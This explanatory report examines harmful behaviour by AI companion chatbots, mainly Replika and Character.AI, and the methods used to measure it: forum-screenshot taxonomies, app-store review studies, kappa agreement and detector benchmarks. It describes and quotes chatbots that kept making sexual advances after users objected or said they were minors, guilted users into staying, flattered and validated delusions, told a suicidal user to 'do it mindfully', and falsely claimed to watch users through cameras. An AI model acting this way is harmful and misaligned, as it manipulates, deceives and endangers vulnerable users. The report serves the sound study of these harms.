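# Harmful behaviour in AI companion apps: harassment, manipulation and the reinforcement of distorted beliefs

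## What companion apps are and how harm in them is measured

An AI companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently, generates the chatbot's replies, and the app gives the chatbot a name, a personality and usually a face. Many people use these apps for fun or company. Some have received unwanted sexual messages, guilt-laden pleas when they tried to log off, or agreement with beliefs that were false and in a few cases dangerous. A few court cases involve users who targeted other people.

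### The apps and their users

Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known companion apps. Unlike Character.AI, Replika gives each user one personalised companion. According to Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024), new users of companion apps usually enter personal details, such as their age and what they are looking for, then customise and name an avatar. Some apps offer only text messages, while others add voice and video.

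Character.AI offers a large collection of chatbot personalities, which it calls characters, many of them written by users. Conversations there are often roleplays, in which the user and chatbot act out a fictional scene, typically with actions written between asterisks. Roleplay makes harmful behaviour harder to judge, because a threat that would be alarming from a confidant may be what the user asked for in a vampire story.

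Appetizer Mobile (2025) reports that the app-data firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps that were earning money in mid-2025, 128 of them released that year. Appfigures included an app if its users could talk to synthetic characters, premade or user-made, that were meant to have a personality.

That definition leaves out ChatGPT, which its maker sells for all kinds of tasks, but people confide in it too. According to a lawsuit summarised by Stanford Medicine (2025), one teenager first used ChatGPT for help with homework and later as a confidant. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) presents the conclusions of a Stanford University workshop co-organised by the AI company Anthropic, including that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". This matters because much of the evidence on delusions comes from general-purpose chatbots, not companion apps.

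People were treating computer programs like people as early as the 1960s, when users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding it did not have. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that modern systems strengthen this effect because people ordinarily meet fluent, responsive language only from other people. They also argue that knowing the other party is a computer may not be enough to stop the reaction. Companion apps add names, faces and emotional language.

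Usage figures vary by source. Character.AI's chief executive put its monthly users at 20 million, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which also reported an average of 80 minutes a day per user. Articles still repeat the 20 million figure, but it is out of date. The company had 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026). Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* gives Replika roughly 2 million monthly users, though it is investor research and not the most reliable source. The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app alone passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, so even if only a small share of them use it for companionship, they could outnumber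 all the users of a companion app.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Such use appears more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion.

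### What long conversations are worth

Companion apps earn money in three main ways, all listed in a December 2025 stock exchange filing by MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs Talkie (Xingye in China). Subscribers pay in advance for premium features. Users also buy credits to spend on virtual items in the app. Advertisers pay too, mostly when a user views or clicks on an advertisement.

Advertising has the most direct link to time spent, because longer chats leave room for more advertisements. Credits work in a similar way when users spend them as they go. A subscription brings in the same revenue however long the subscriber talks, so the company benefits from renewals, and a user who feels attached is more likely to renew. Replika charges for features that deepen the bond. According to Sacra, its subscription unlocks voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes.

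Every reply takes computing power, so users who chat more also cost more to serve. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes this pressure across the whole business. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that Character.AI raised its monthly advertising revenue from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months but was still losing $8 million a month, with computing making up 45% of its costs. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), announced a court-supervised sale. The app is still running, but the company will wind it down if no suitable buyer appears.

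Companies have an incentive to prolong conversations, but it has limits. To show that a company acted on that incentive, someone has to look at what its chatbot does when a user tries to leave.

### Three patterns of harmful behaviour

Harassment is sexual, demeaning or threatening behaviour that the user does not welcome. For example, a companion might sexually proposition a user who tells it about a bad day at work, then do so again after she types "stop".

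Manipulation is influence through guilt, deceit or pressure rather than through reasons the user would accept. For example, a user types "good night, I have an exam tomorrow", and the character replies that it will sit alone in the dark until he comes back.

A chatbot reinforces a distorted belief when it confirms or builds on something false that the user believes about themselves or the world. For example, a man writes that his neighbours are sending him coded messages through their number plates, and the chatbot offers to help him decode them. Such a belief is a delusion if it persists despite contrary evidence. Many distorted beliefs fall short of delusion, such as a user's conviction that all their friends secretly despise them.

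Researchers often connect this last pattern with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whatever the facts. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with manipulation because both can sound warm and keep a person talking, but a sycophantic chatbot goes along with what the user already believes or wants to do, while a manipulative one pushes the user towards something else. A purely sycophantic chatbot would compliment the student with the exam on his self-discipline and let him go to bed, whereas a manipulative one would try to keep him up. A single message can be both sycophantic and manipulative, as when a character flatters a user by claiming that nobody else understands him and then asks him not to go out. In the Elon University survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it seemed to want to keep them talking.

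All three patterns are harmful behaviour, meaning something the chatbot writes or does that could hurt someone. Harm is the resulting damage, such as distress, a worsened illness or an injury. A chatbot's plea not to leave may make one user roll his eyes and close the app, while the same words may keep another awake until four in the morning. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) separates the two by treating each link from a chatbot's trait to a human harm as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

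Few of those tests exist. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists sycophancy and the prolonging of conversations among the design features that researchers associate with emotional harm, but it reports mostly correlation and little evidence of cause and effect across the population. Lonely or unwell people may turn to chatbots more in the first place, which makes both the correlations and the mixed survey findings on well-being harder to interpret.

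### Why the evidence is indirect

Chatbot use is harder to study than social media was because the conversations are private, according to Newsday's report on the Elon survey. Researchers have collected millions of public social media posts, but the user is the only person who reads a conversation with a companion. The company keeps the full record of a user's conversations, the chat log, on its servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access to such data among the main obstacles to independent research on how chatbots affect people.

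Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to share their logs, but protecting users' privacy is a good reason too. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, and sharing complete logs would expose these disclosures. Linthicum reports a call for partnerships that combine company data with academic independence. For now, outsiders can rarely check how a company counted when it publishes a figure from its own logs.

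Researchers therefore rely on whatever evidence they can get. Users post screenshots on forums and leave reviews in app stores. Some give interviews, keep diaries, answer surveys, donate their chat logs or take part in experiments. Relatives and clinicians describe what they saw happen to users. Researchers and journalists open test accounts, posing as a child or as a person in crisis, and record the replies. Lawsuits and criminal trials bring private conversations into the public record. Each source covers a different part of what happens on the apps, and three ideas from measurement help in judging how far findings from one part apply to the whole.

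### Denominators

How common a problem looks depends on whether it is measured as a share of users or of messages. Bengio and colleagues cite figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in about 0.15% of users active in a given week and in 0.03% of messages. Both figures are correct, but the share of messages is lower because attached users also send ordinary messages, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets. Quoting only the 0.03% would make the problem look five times smaller.

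A small share of users can also be a large number of people. The same report estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. That figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse, because some people in any large population, including chatbot users, are in crisis in any given week.

The Elon survey's headline figure of 27% of adult internet users is broader than it may appear, because it includes people who used a chatbot for amusement, as 66% of the group had. Only 20% of the group had used one for company when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of adult internet users. The 35% of the group who found their chatbot too agreeable make up about 9% of adult internet users, although 35% is the right figure for a question about companion users.

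Figures for time spent also depend on the unit of measurement. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, found an average of 3.5 minutes per session, while the Character.AI figure is 80 minutes per user per day. Both can be right, because the first is an average across the market, the second covers a single app, and a devoted user opens the app many times a day.

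### Selection bias

Selection bias is the distortion caused by studying cases that differ systematically from those left out. Suppose an app has 1,000 users and its chatbot harasses 50 of them. One in five of the harassed users posts about the app online, compared with one in fifty of the other users. That makes 10 posts about harassment and 19 about other things. A researcher who reads every post will find harassment in 34% of them, even though only 5% of users were harassed.

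Posts and surveys can also undercount harm, because embarrassed users stay silent and people in hospital with psychosis do not fill in questionnaires. Collecting more posts from the same kind of user does not remove the bias in the sample.

Careful surveys try to limit the problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the methodology statement for the Elon survey, reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults who use the internet, then matched them down to 4,031 by age, gender, race and education so that the sample resembled the country. Of these, 1,000 qualified as companion users. Because YouGov also interviewed people who did not qualify, the survey has a denominator, which a collection of forum posts lacks. Still, everyone in the survey belonged to an online panel and agreed to answer, and matching on age or education cannot correct for traits nobody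 recorded, such as loneliness.

A skewed sample can still be evidence that a behaviour occurs. Ten authentic screenshots of a chatbot ignoring the word "stop" prove that it happens and can show what it looks like, but they cannot show how often it happens.

### Cohen's kappa

To decide whether a message counts as harassment or manipulation, researchers usually have two people, called coders, label the same messages separately and then compare their labels. When there are too many messages for people to read, researchers may use a language model, called a model annotator, to label them and check its labels against those of human coders in the same way.

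Simple agreement flatters the coders. If harassment is rare, two people who hardly read the messages and nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 messages, each flags 20 as harassment, and they give the same label to 90. Observed agreement is 0.90. If each had flagged 20% at random, both would have flagged a given message with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would have left it unflagged with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

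If each coder instead flags only 5 messages and they still agree on 90 of the 100, the 10 disagreements account for all ten flags, so the coders never flag the same message. Chance agreement is now 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, so a study of rare behaviour that reports only raw agreement gives readers little information about how reliable its labels are.

Researchers commonly treat kappa values above roughly 0.6 as substantial agreement, though this threshold doesn't follow from the formula. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two coders can make the same mistake, such as labelling a consensual roleplay as harassment.

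## Screenshots from a Replika forum: a taxonomy of harmful behaviour

Many Replika users post screenshots of their companion's messages on the Reddit forum r/replika. Some are tender or funny, and others show the chatbot insulting or propositioning the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected six years of these screenshots for *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) and sorted the harmful ones by what the chatbot did. At least three later datasets use all or most of their categories, so how they defined them matters well beyond Replika.

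### From screenshots to labels

The team downloaded 110,258 posts and 40,243 images, mostly screenshots, that users had uploaded between March 2017 and March 2023. They extracted the words from the images with a text-recognition program, then attributed text on the left of the screen to Replika and text on the right to the user. After they removed 4,853 images without usable text, 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users remained. Each excerpt came with the user's post, which sometimes showed whether the user was amused, hurt or frightened.

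Two researchers first coded 400 excerpts using categories from existing lists of AI harms, and they often disagreed. Those lists dealt mainly with outcomes, such as financial loss, and had no suitable category for a companion that manipulated its user or claimed to be cheating on them. The researchers therefore classified behaviours instead, borrowing ideas such as disregard and infidelity from studies of human relationships. Using the new list, which grew to 13 behaviours, both coded another 400 excerpts and reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category. They then divided 1,200 more between them, so only one person judged each.

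GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled the remaining 33,390 excerpts without human coders. Its instructions defined each behaviour, gave examples, and required a category, or zero for no harm, with a reason of at most 20 words. It first labelled the 2,000 excerpts that people had already coded, and its labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.66.

An excerpt counted as harmful if the user reported harm or reacted with an emotion such as anger or fear, or if Replika's behaviour could have hurt someone even though nobody complained. The totals therefore measure harmful behaviour and give little information about how many people were harmed.

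All of these conversations predate today's models. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that companions relied on scripts and stored replies before large language models, and some of the excerpts look like a weak program failing to follow the conversation. When one user mentioned that their daughter was being bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake, but it can fail in other ways. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) ran 1,674 simulated conversations with Replika and found that its supportive, mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour by users.

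### Thirteen behaviours

The 13 behaviours fall into six categories. The last column below divides each count by all 35,390 excerpts.

| Category | Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence (34.3%) | Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| | Antisocial behaviour | 1,036 | 10% | 2.9% |
| | Physical aggression | 825 | 8% | 2.3% |
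| Relational transgression (25.9%) | Disregard | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| | Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| | Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| | Infidelity | 314 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Misinformation (18.7%) | Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%) | Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| | Biased opinion | 314 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) | Substance abuse | 468 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
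| | Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Privacy violations (4.1%) | Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The counts add up to 10,314, but Zhang and colleagues report 10,371 harmful excerpts elsewhere in the paper and do not explain the difference of 57. It is too small to affect any of the percentages much.

Sexual misconduct accounts for 16.3% of harmful excerpts and 4.7% of all excerpts. Neither figure is the share of all Replika conversations that involve sexual misconduct, because the first counts only harmful excerpts and both cover only what people posted. The category includes advances that continued after the user objected, sexual conversations involving minors, and remarks that made light of practices such as incest.

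Replika offered erotic roleplay to paying adults. Some users who saw the companion only as a friend, and some who were underage, reported unsolicited advances. The company removed the feature in early 2023, then restored it for selected users a month later.

Much of the rest of the "harassment and violence" category does not involve harassing the user. Antisocial behaviour includes a Replika that proposed robbing a bank "just for fun". Most of the physical aggression took place in roleplay, though some of it was clearly unwelcome. When one user typed that they were falling to the ground, Replika acted out shooting them in the head, and the user was plainly shocked.

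Relational transgression, the most original part of the taxonomy, covers behaviour that breaks the rules people expect a partner or friend to follow. One example is infidelity, in which the chatbot claims to love or sleep with someone else. One user wrote that their Replika had cheated and "liked it", and was hurt even though no affair had taken place.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish control from manipulation by how open the behaviour is. They classed a Replika as controlling when it told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. They classed another as manipulative when it asked for a necklace after the user had run out of coins to buy it. A wider definition of manipulation, covering the use of guilt, deceit or pressure, would include much of both categories, which together make up 1,004 excerpts, or 2.8% of the total.

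The most common single behaviour is misinformation, which ranges from the claim that the French Open is a golf tournament to conspiracy theories about vaccines and statements such as "I don't feel like an AI anymore". The privacy category is just as mixed, and includes a violation that Replika invented. When a user asked for the most socially unacceptable thing it had ever done, Replika answered that it had probably sneaked into a house and used a hidden camera.

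The total number of harmful excerpts is a poor guide to danger because a mistake about tennis and encouragement to commit suicide each count as one. The counts for individual behaviours are more useful if the reader knows what each one includes.

### Who started it and how far the chatbot joined in

A chatbot might suggest drugs to a user who had not mentioned them, or encourage a user who had. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such cases by who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or tolerated it, which gives four roles.

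| | Replika takes part directly | Replika encourages it or lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Replika starts it** | *Perpetrator.* A user asks what Replika has learned about them, and it answers "You're a failure." | *Instigator.* Replika brings up drug use, says it has always found it cool and adds that it likes to smoke. |
| **The user starts it** | *Facilitator.* In a roleplay, a user passes Replika a cannabis cigarette, and it smokes along and hands over more. | *Enabler.* A user talks of diving off a tall building, and Replika answers "LETS DO IT!!!" |

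The grid is meant to help assign responsibility and choose a remedy. If the chatbot is the perpetrator, Zhang and colleagues place the greatest responsibility on its developers and recommend work on training data and moderation. If it is a facilitator or enabler, the company has failed to install safeguards that detect where a conversation is going and intervene.

Enabling is the hardest of the four to catch with a simple filter. One user said they planned to die the next day, and Replika told them to do it mindfully and do their best. The reply is dangerous only as an answer to the user's message, so a filter that checked Replika's messages one at a time would have missed it.

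The taxonomy has no category for distorted beliefs, but most of the collection's examples involving them also fall under the enabler role. Replika agreed with users who belittled themselves, and when one user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, it replied that it loved him too. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency algorithmic conformity, which is similar to sycophancy.

Screenshots are weak evidence of who started a harmful exchange, because the user decides where they begin. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. A screenshot that began just after the user handed over the weapon would make Replika look like the perpetrator.

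Facilitators are also hard to distinguish from enablers when the chatbot can act only in words. When a user wanted to drink heavily, Replika replied that it would be pleased to help. The researchers treat this as facilitation, though it is unclear what help Replika could have given. The grid is useful for thinking about individual cases, but the researchers count only the 13 behaviours, not the four roles, and report no kappa for the roles. There is therefore no evidence yet on how often each role occurs or whether two coders would assign the same one.

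### Why GPT-4o found more harm than people did

The human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), compared with 10,371 of 35,390 (29.3%) in the full collection. The researchers drew the 2,000 at random, so the two shares should be close. At the human coders' rate, the full collection would contain about 8,030 harmful excerpts, roughly 2,340 fewer than the published total.

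Sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than six percentage points, because a random sample of 2,000 estimates the share to within about two points either way. The more likely explanation is that GPT-4o labelled things harmful more readily than people did.

If the total includes the 454 cases found by hand, GPT-4o flagged 9,917 of its 33,390 excerpts. At their earlier rate, human coders would have flagged about 7,580. So at least 24% of GPT-4o's flags were on excerpts that human coders would not have flagged, and the share is higher if GPT-4o also missed some that they would have flagged.

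A second check by Zhang and colleagues gave a similar result. They hand-labelled 30 excerpts that GPT-4o had flagged in each category, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's with a kappa of 0.75. With 13 categories of equal size, chance agreement is at most 1 in 13, or about 0.08, so the human coders gave the same label as GPT-4o about 77% of the time. For the other 23%, they either chose another category or saw no harm. The check covered only flagged excerpts, so it could not reveal harmful ones that GPT-4o had missed.

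GPT-4o may have flagged some things that tired coders missed, but it also flagged too much in a later test on the same forum, r/replika. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) compared 20 language models' labels for 2,123 conversations with a human annotator's. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 86%, but it flagged 25% of the 465 harmless conversations.

That 25% probably overstates its error rate on ordinary posts. Ren and colleagues picked conversations that at least four of six smaller models had classified as unsafe, so even the harmless ones looked suspicious. One harmless example, which some models labelled physical aggression, was an adventure story in which strangers dragged the user's character away while Replika's character crept towards the exit.

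For the whole collection, 22.7% is the better estimate because people read the excerpts it is based on. The published counts for individual behaviours come mostly from GPT-4o and may well be too high, though nobody knows by how much for each one.

### How well detectors work

Zhang and colleagues recommend interrupting dangerous conversations as they happen. A reliable detector could make this possible, and could also spare researchers from reading intimate messages. Several groups have built test collections to measure how close current models come to that reliability.

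In *AICompanionBench*, accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to 86% for GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues found that larger models usually did better, but that reasoning before answering did not consistently help. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of harmless conversations, while a small Qwen model flagged 3%.

Manipulation was the hardest behaviour for the models to identify. When they labelled a conversation as manipulation, even the best model was right only 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the best model on sexual behaviour.

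The accuracy scores rely on labels from a single person, whose initial labels agreed with the models' combined verdict at a kappa of only 0.59. That person then revised the labels after seeing the verdict, which may have favoured models that tend to agree with the majority. Ren and colleagues also counted sexual conversations that the user enjoyed, which partly explains why sexual behaviour makes up about 48% of their collection. That figure is not comparable with the 16.3% in the original taxonomy.

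Three of the researchers behind the Replika taxonomy helped create another collection, CompanionHarm, in 2026. It contains 1,391 real dialogues with AI companions, 971 safe and 420 unsafe, labelled using the taxonomy's 13 behaviours (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CompanionSafe*).

Liao and colleagues used it to test a detector of their own, CompanionGuard. They built this by taking Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, and training it further on 16,846 examples from simulated companion conversations. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged dialogues that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe dialogues that the detector flags:

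F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 100 is perfect. For comparison, the last column below shows the score a useless detector would get by flagging every dialogue.

| Test collection | Llama Guard 3 with the 13 behaviours | CompanionGuard | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dialogues by Liao and colleagues | 26.4 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| CompanionHarm | 27.5 | 42.0 | 46.4 |
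| Conversations from Ren and colleagues | 30.4 | 59.3 | 87.7 |

The extra training greatly improved the original filter. But CompanionGuard's F1 score was much lower on real dialogues than on simulated ones, and on both real collections it scored below a detector that flagged everything. This doesn't make flagging everything a sensible policy, because F1 doesn't count the harmless conversations that a detector correctly leaves unflagged.

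Accuracy does include that credit, but CompanionGuard's result is only slightly better by that measure. It scored 73.5% on CompanionHarm, and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 69.8%.

Even on the simulated dialogues, CompanionGuard's performance depended heavily on the behaviour. It scored 78 for control and 76 for infidelity, but 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard. Llama Guard 3, a general filter, scored zero on all four. A company relying on such a filter could find no manipulation in its logs and wrongly conclude that its chatbot did not manipulate anyone.

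### What a forum cannot count

The 22.7% and 29.3% figures are shares of what users chose to post, so they don't measure how often harmful behaviour occurs in ordinary Replika conversations. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, so the 10,149 people in the collection are about one in a thousand, and nobody knows how many conversations their screenshots came from. Some contributors, like the users who handed out virtual weapons, provoked the shocking replies they posted.

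Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that forum contributors may differ from other users. App store reviews can come from people who never visit Reddit, though reviewers are self-selected too.

The figures do not show what share of users encountered harmful behaviour either. Contributors posted about 3.5 excerpts each on average, and some surely posted many more, but the paper does not report how many different people posted an excerpt showing harmful behaviour. An upset user who uploaded one long argument as five screenshots would be counted five times.

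Screenshots also don't show how a conversation developed. The conversations collected by Ren and colleagues averaged only seven messages, and simulations suggest that such a short excerpt can miss a lot that happens before or after it. Liao and colleagues had ten general-purpose models play companion characters while another model, acting as the user, tried to draw out harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of dialogues turned unsafe when the companion replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times. In 84% of the unsafe dialogues with seven replies, the first reply was safe.

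These rates depend on how hard the simulated user pushes. In a smaller comparison, replacing the model that played the user lowered the overall share of unsafe dialogues from 18.7% to 5.1%. So the simulations cannot be used to estimate the missing rate for real users, but they suggest that a short excerpt can leave out the point at which a conversation went wrong.

Longer records avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated between 2023 and 2025, excluding anyone who had given only screenshots. They also removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because they were entirely roleplay. Of the remaining 114, which came from 110 people, about 12 (10.5%) showed visible signs of relational harm. Nguyen and colleagues looked for adverse consequences that arose within or through the relationship with the chatbot, whereas Zhang and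 colleagues looked for bad behaviour by the chatbot. The lower figure therefore does not show that harmful behaviour is overrepresented on the forum by a factor of two or three.

The donors selected themselves as well. Of 303 users in the original survey, 167 agreed to share anything. The same problem affects other collections of full logs, such as the one from 19 people who experienced delusions.

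The forum does provide variety. It drew thousands of users and revealed behaviours, such as disregard and infidelity, that were missing from earlier lists of AI harms. A survey limited to the harms on those lists would not have found them.

### Soulmates, coaches and reported harm

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied forum posts to learn how people felt the relationship had affected them, which the screenshots in the earlier study seldom showed. They gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, up to October 2025, and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with an AI companion. Some of these companions were general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that users had turned into partners or friends.

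The researchers grouped the companions into ten relationship roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher, coach and guardian. These roles describe what the companion was to the user and are unrelated to the perpetrator and enabler in the earlier grid. The team then collected 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms that users reported, and compared the harms with a standard list of signs of behavioural addiction.

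Soulmates offered emotional support, but users also associated them with emotional manipulation, distress and strong attachment. With romantic partners, the most prominent sign was mood modification (38%), the use of the chatbot to regulate one's feelings. Users credited coaches and guardians with personal growth and help with tasks, but posts about them more often described disruption to offline relationships and personal goals (25% for coaches and 19% for guardians).

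People may let a coach's advice reorganise their lives, or they may look for a coach when their work or relationships are already in trouble. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using posts written afterwards. The signs of addiction are also the researchers' interpretation of what users wrote, not a diagnosis.

These posts share much of the screenshot study's selection bias, since about 62% of them come from r/replika. Agarwal and colleagues took only posts with a popularity score above 25 from r/CharacterAI, which was too large to include in full. Those posts were selected twice, first by users who found an experience worth describing and then by other users who upvoted the description.

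## App-store reviews reporting sexual harassment

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched six years of user reviews of Replika on Google's app store for complaints of unwelcome sexual behaviour by the chatbot and found 800. The reviews rarely show the conversation, but they usually make clear whether the user minded the chatbot's behaviour, which people judging a screenshot often have to guess.

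### From 154,315 reviews to 800

The researchers, from Drexel University, collected 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the American version of the store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped 51,730 that were either shorter than six tokens (words or pieces of words), because these lacked context, or longer than 68, to save on processing costs. They then used a program that classifies the tone of a text to select the 35,105 negative reviews.

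Two people read 500 reviews and marked those that reported unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.994. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model at the time, labelled the same reviews, and its agreement with them was 0.80 on a version of kappa that allows for more than two coders. GPT-4 scored 0.84 but cost too much to run on all 35,105 reviews. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of them, and the human coders rejected 240 of those, leaving 800.

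That check caught reviews the model had wrongly flagged, but not the complaints it had missed among the other 34,065 reviews. The agreement scores don't help much in estimating how many it missed either. A kappa of 0.994 on 500 reviews is possible only if the coders disagreed about a single review and about a fifth or more of the 500 concerned harassment. In the full set of negative reviews the share was nearer 2%, so the model was tested on a sample with a far higher share of complaints than the full set.

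Two coders practised on successive samples of 80 from the 800 reviews until their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.64 for every label. One of them then coded the rest alone.

### What the reviewers described

Seven of the 13 labels concern the circumstances of the harassment. A review could receive several labels. The last column of the table below excludes the 317 reviews that were too vague to classify.

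| Complaint | Reviews | Share of all 800 | Share of the 483 with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika persisted despite objections | 177 | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% | 21.9% |
| Sexual content used to sell subscriptions | 93 | 11.6% | 19.3% |
| Safety features failed | 85 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the chat | 79 | 9.9% | 16.4% |
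| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| No details | 317 | 39.6% | |

Drexel University's press release *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* presents the 22% as a share of users, but it is a share of the complaints. The 177 reviews make up about 0.1% of all reviews collected.

Many reviewers had told Replika "no" or "stop". Some had used its controls, either downvoting its advances or choosing a relationship setting that should have prevented them. One had picked "brother" to avoid flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Even a user who had paid for the romantic setting complained that Replika assaulted them in a roleplay.

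In 21 reviews (2.6%), users said they were minors, including one who said they were in elementary school. They expressed disgust more often than fear. Some users reported that sexual roleplay continued after they told Replika they were underage. More of the reviewers could well have been minors, since people have little reason to state their age in an app review.

Adults also wrote of disgust and anger, and a few described more severe distress. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika threatened to chase them. Another had installed the app to cope with anxiety and called the experience traumatic. Some of the fear came from false claims by Replika, such as that it was watching users through their cameras. A few reviewers concluded that real people were typing the messages.

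Another 39 reviewers had wanted a friend or a therapist and were disappointed, and 24 said the sexual behaviour got in the way of the support they had come for. Young adults interviewed about dating an AI have also complained of unwanted sexualisation.

### From complaints to users

The 800 complaints are about 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected. The 0.5% figure includes in its total 51,730 reviews that were discarded for their length and never checked for complaints. Excluding those reviews, the share is 0.8%.

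The share of users whom Replika harassed could be lower than any of these figures, because people with a grievance have more reason to write a review. The 2.3% also depends on what else users complained about, so a month of crashes and billing errors would lower it even if Replika harassed just as many people.

The true share could also be much higher. Some users delete an app without reviewing it, the length limit removed the most detailed reviews, and the tone filter could have removed friendly reviews that mentioned an unwanted advance in passing. Complaints peaked at nearly 3% of a month's reviews, about six times the average. Namvarpour and colleagues date the peak to December 2023, which is after their data end, but their timeline suggests December 2022. That was just before newspapers began covering the story, so their coverage cannot have caused the peak.

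Even if a different person wrote each of the 800 reviews, the reviewers would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of Replika's registered users. That is a minimum for the share of users who were harassed, and it is almost no help in estimating the true share.

The store gave the researchers no information about reviewers' ages, and nobody could confirm from a review which relationship setting the user had chosen or what they had typed first. Someone who flirted with Replika and disliked the reply could describe it as unprovoked. The forum screenshots labelled as sexual misconduct at least show some of the messages.

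### Training data, ratings and the paywall

Researchers have offered three explanations for Replika's behaviour, and each fits some of the complaints better than others.

One possible explanation for the harassment is that the model learned it from its training text. According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, the company's website mentions more than 100 million dialogues from across the web. Complaints became more common after Replika began generating replies with GPT-2 in March 2020 and GPT-3 that June, a change that probably reduced its reliance on lines written by people. But the timing is weak evidence, because some complaints date from 2017 and the pandemic brought in new users at about the same time as the new models.

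A second explanation is that Replika learned to flirt from users' ratings. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that its main users were young men, who were also more likely to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model tuned to please them might treat everyone else the same way. Replika's developer, Luka, confirmed to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it refined its model using reactions such as "love" and "offensive". Luka said it also used snippets of the rated conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. The Garante summarises the company's letters in its decision on the app, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

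This could also explain why downvoting seemed useless, since one person's votes would have little effect on a model shared by millions. But nobody outside Luka has seen the ratings, so there is no direct evidence that users rewarded sexual replies.

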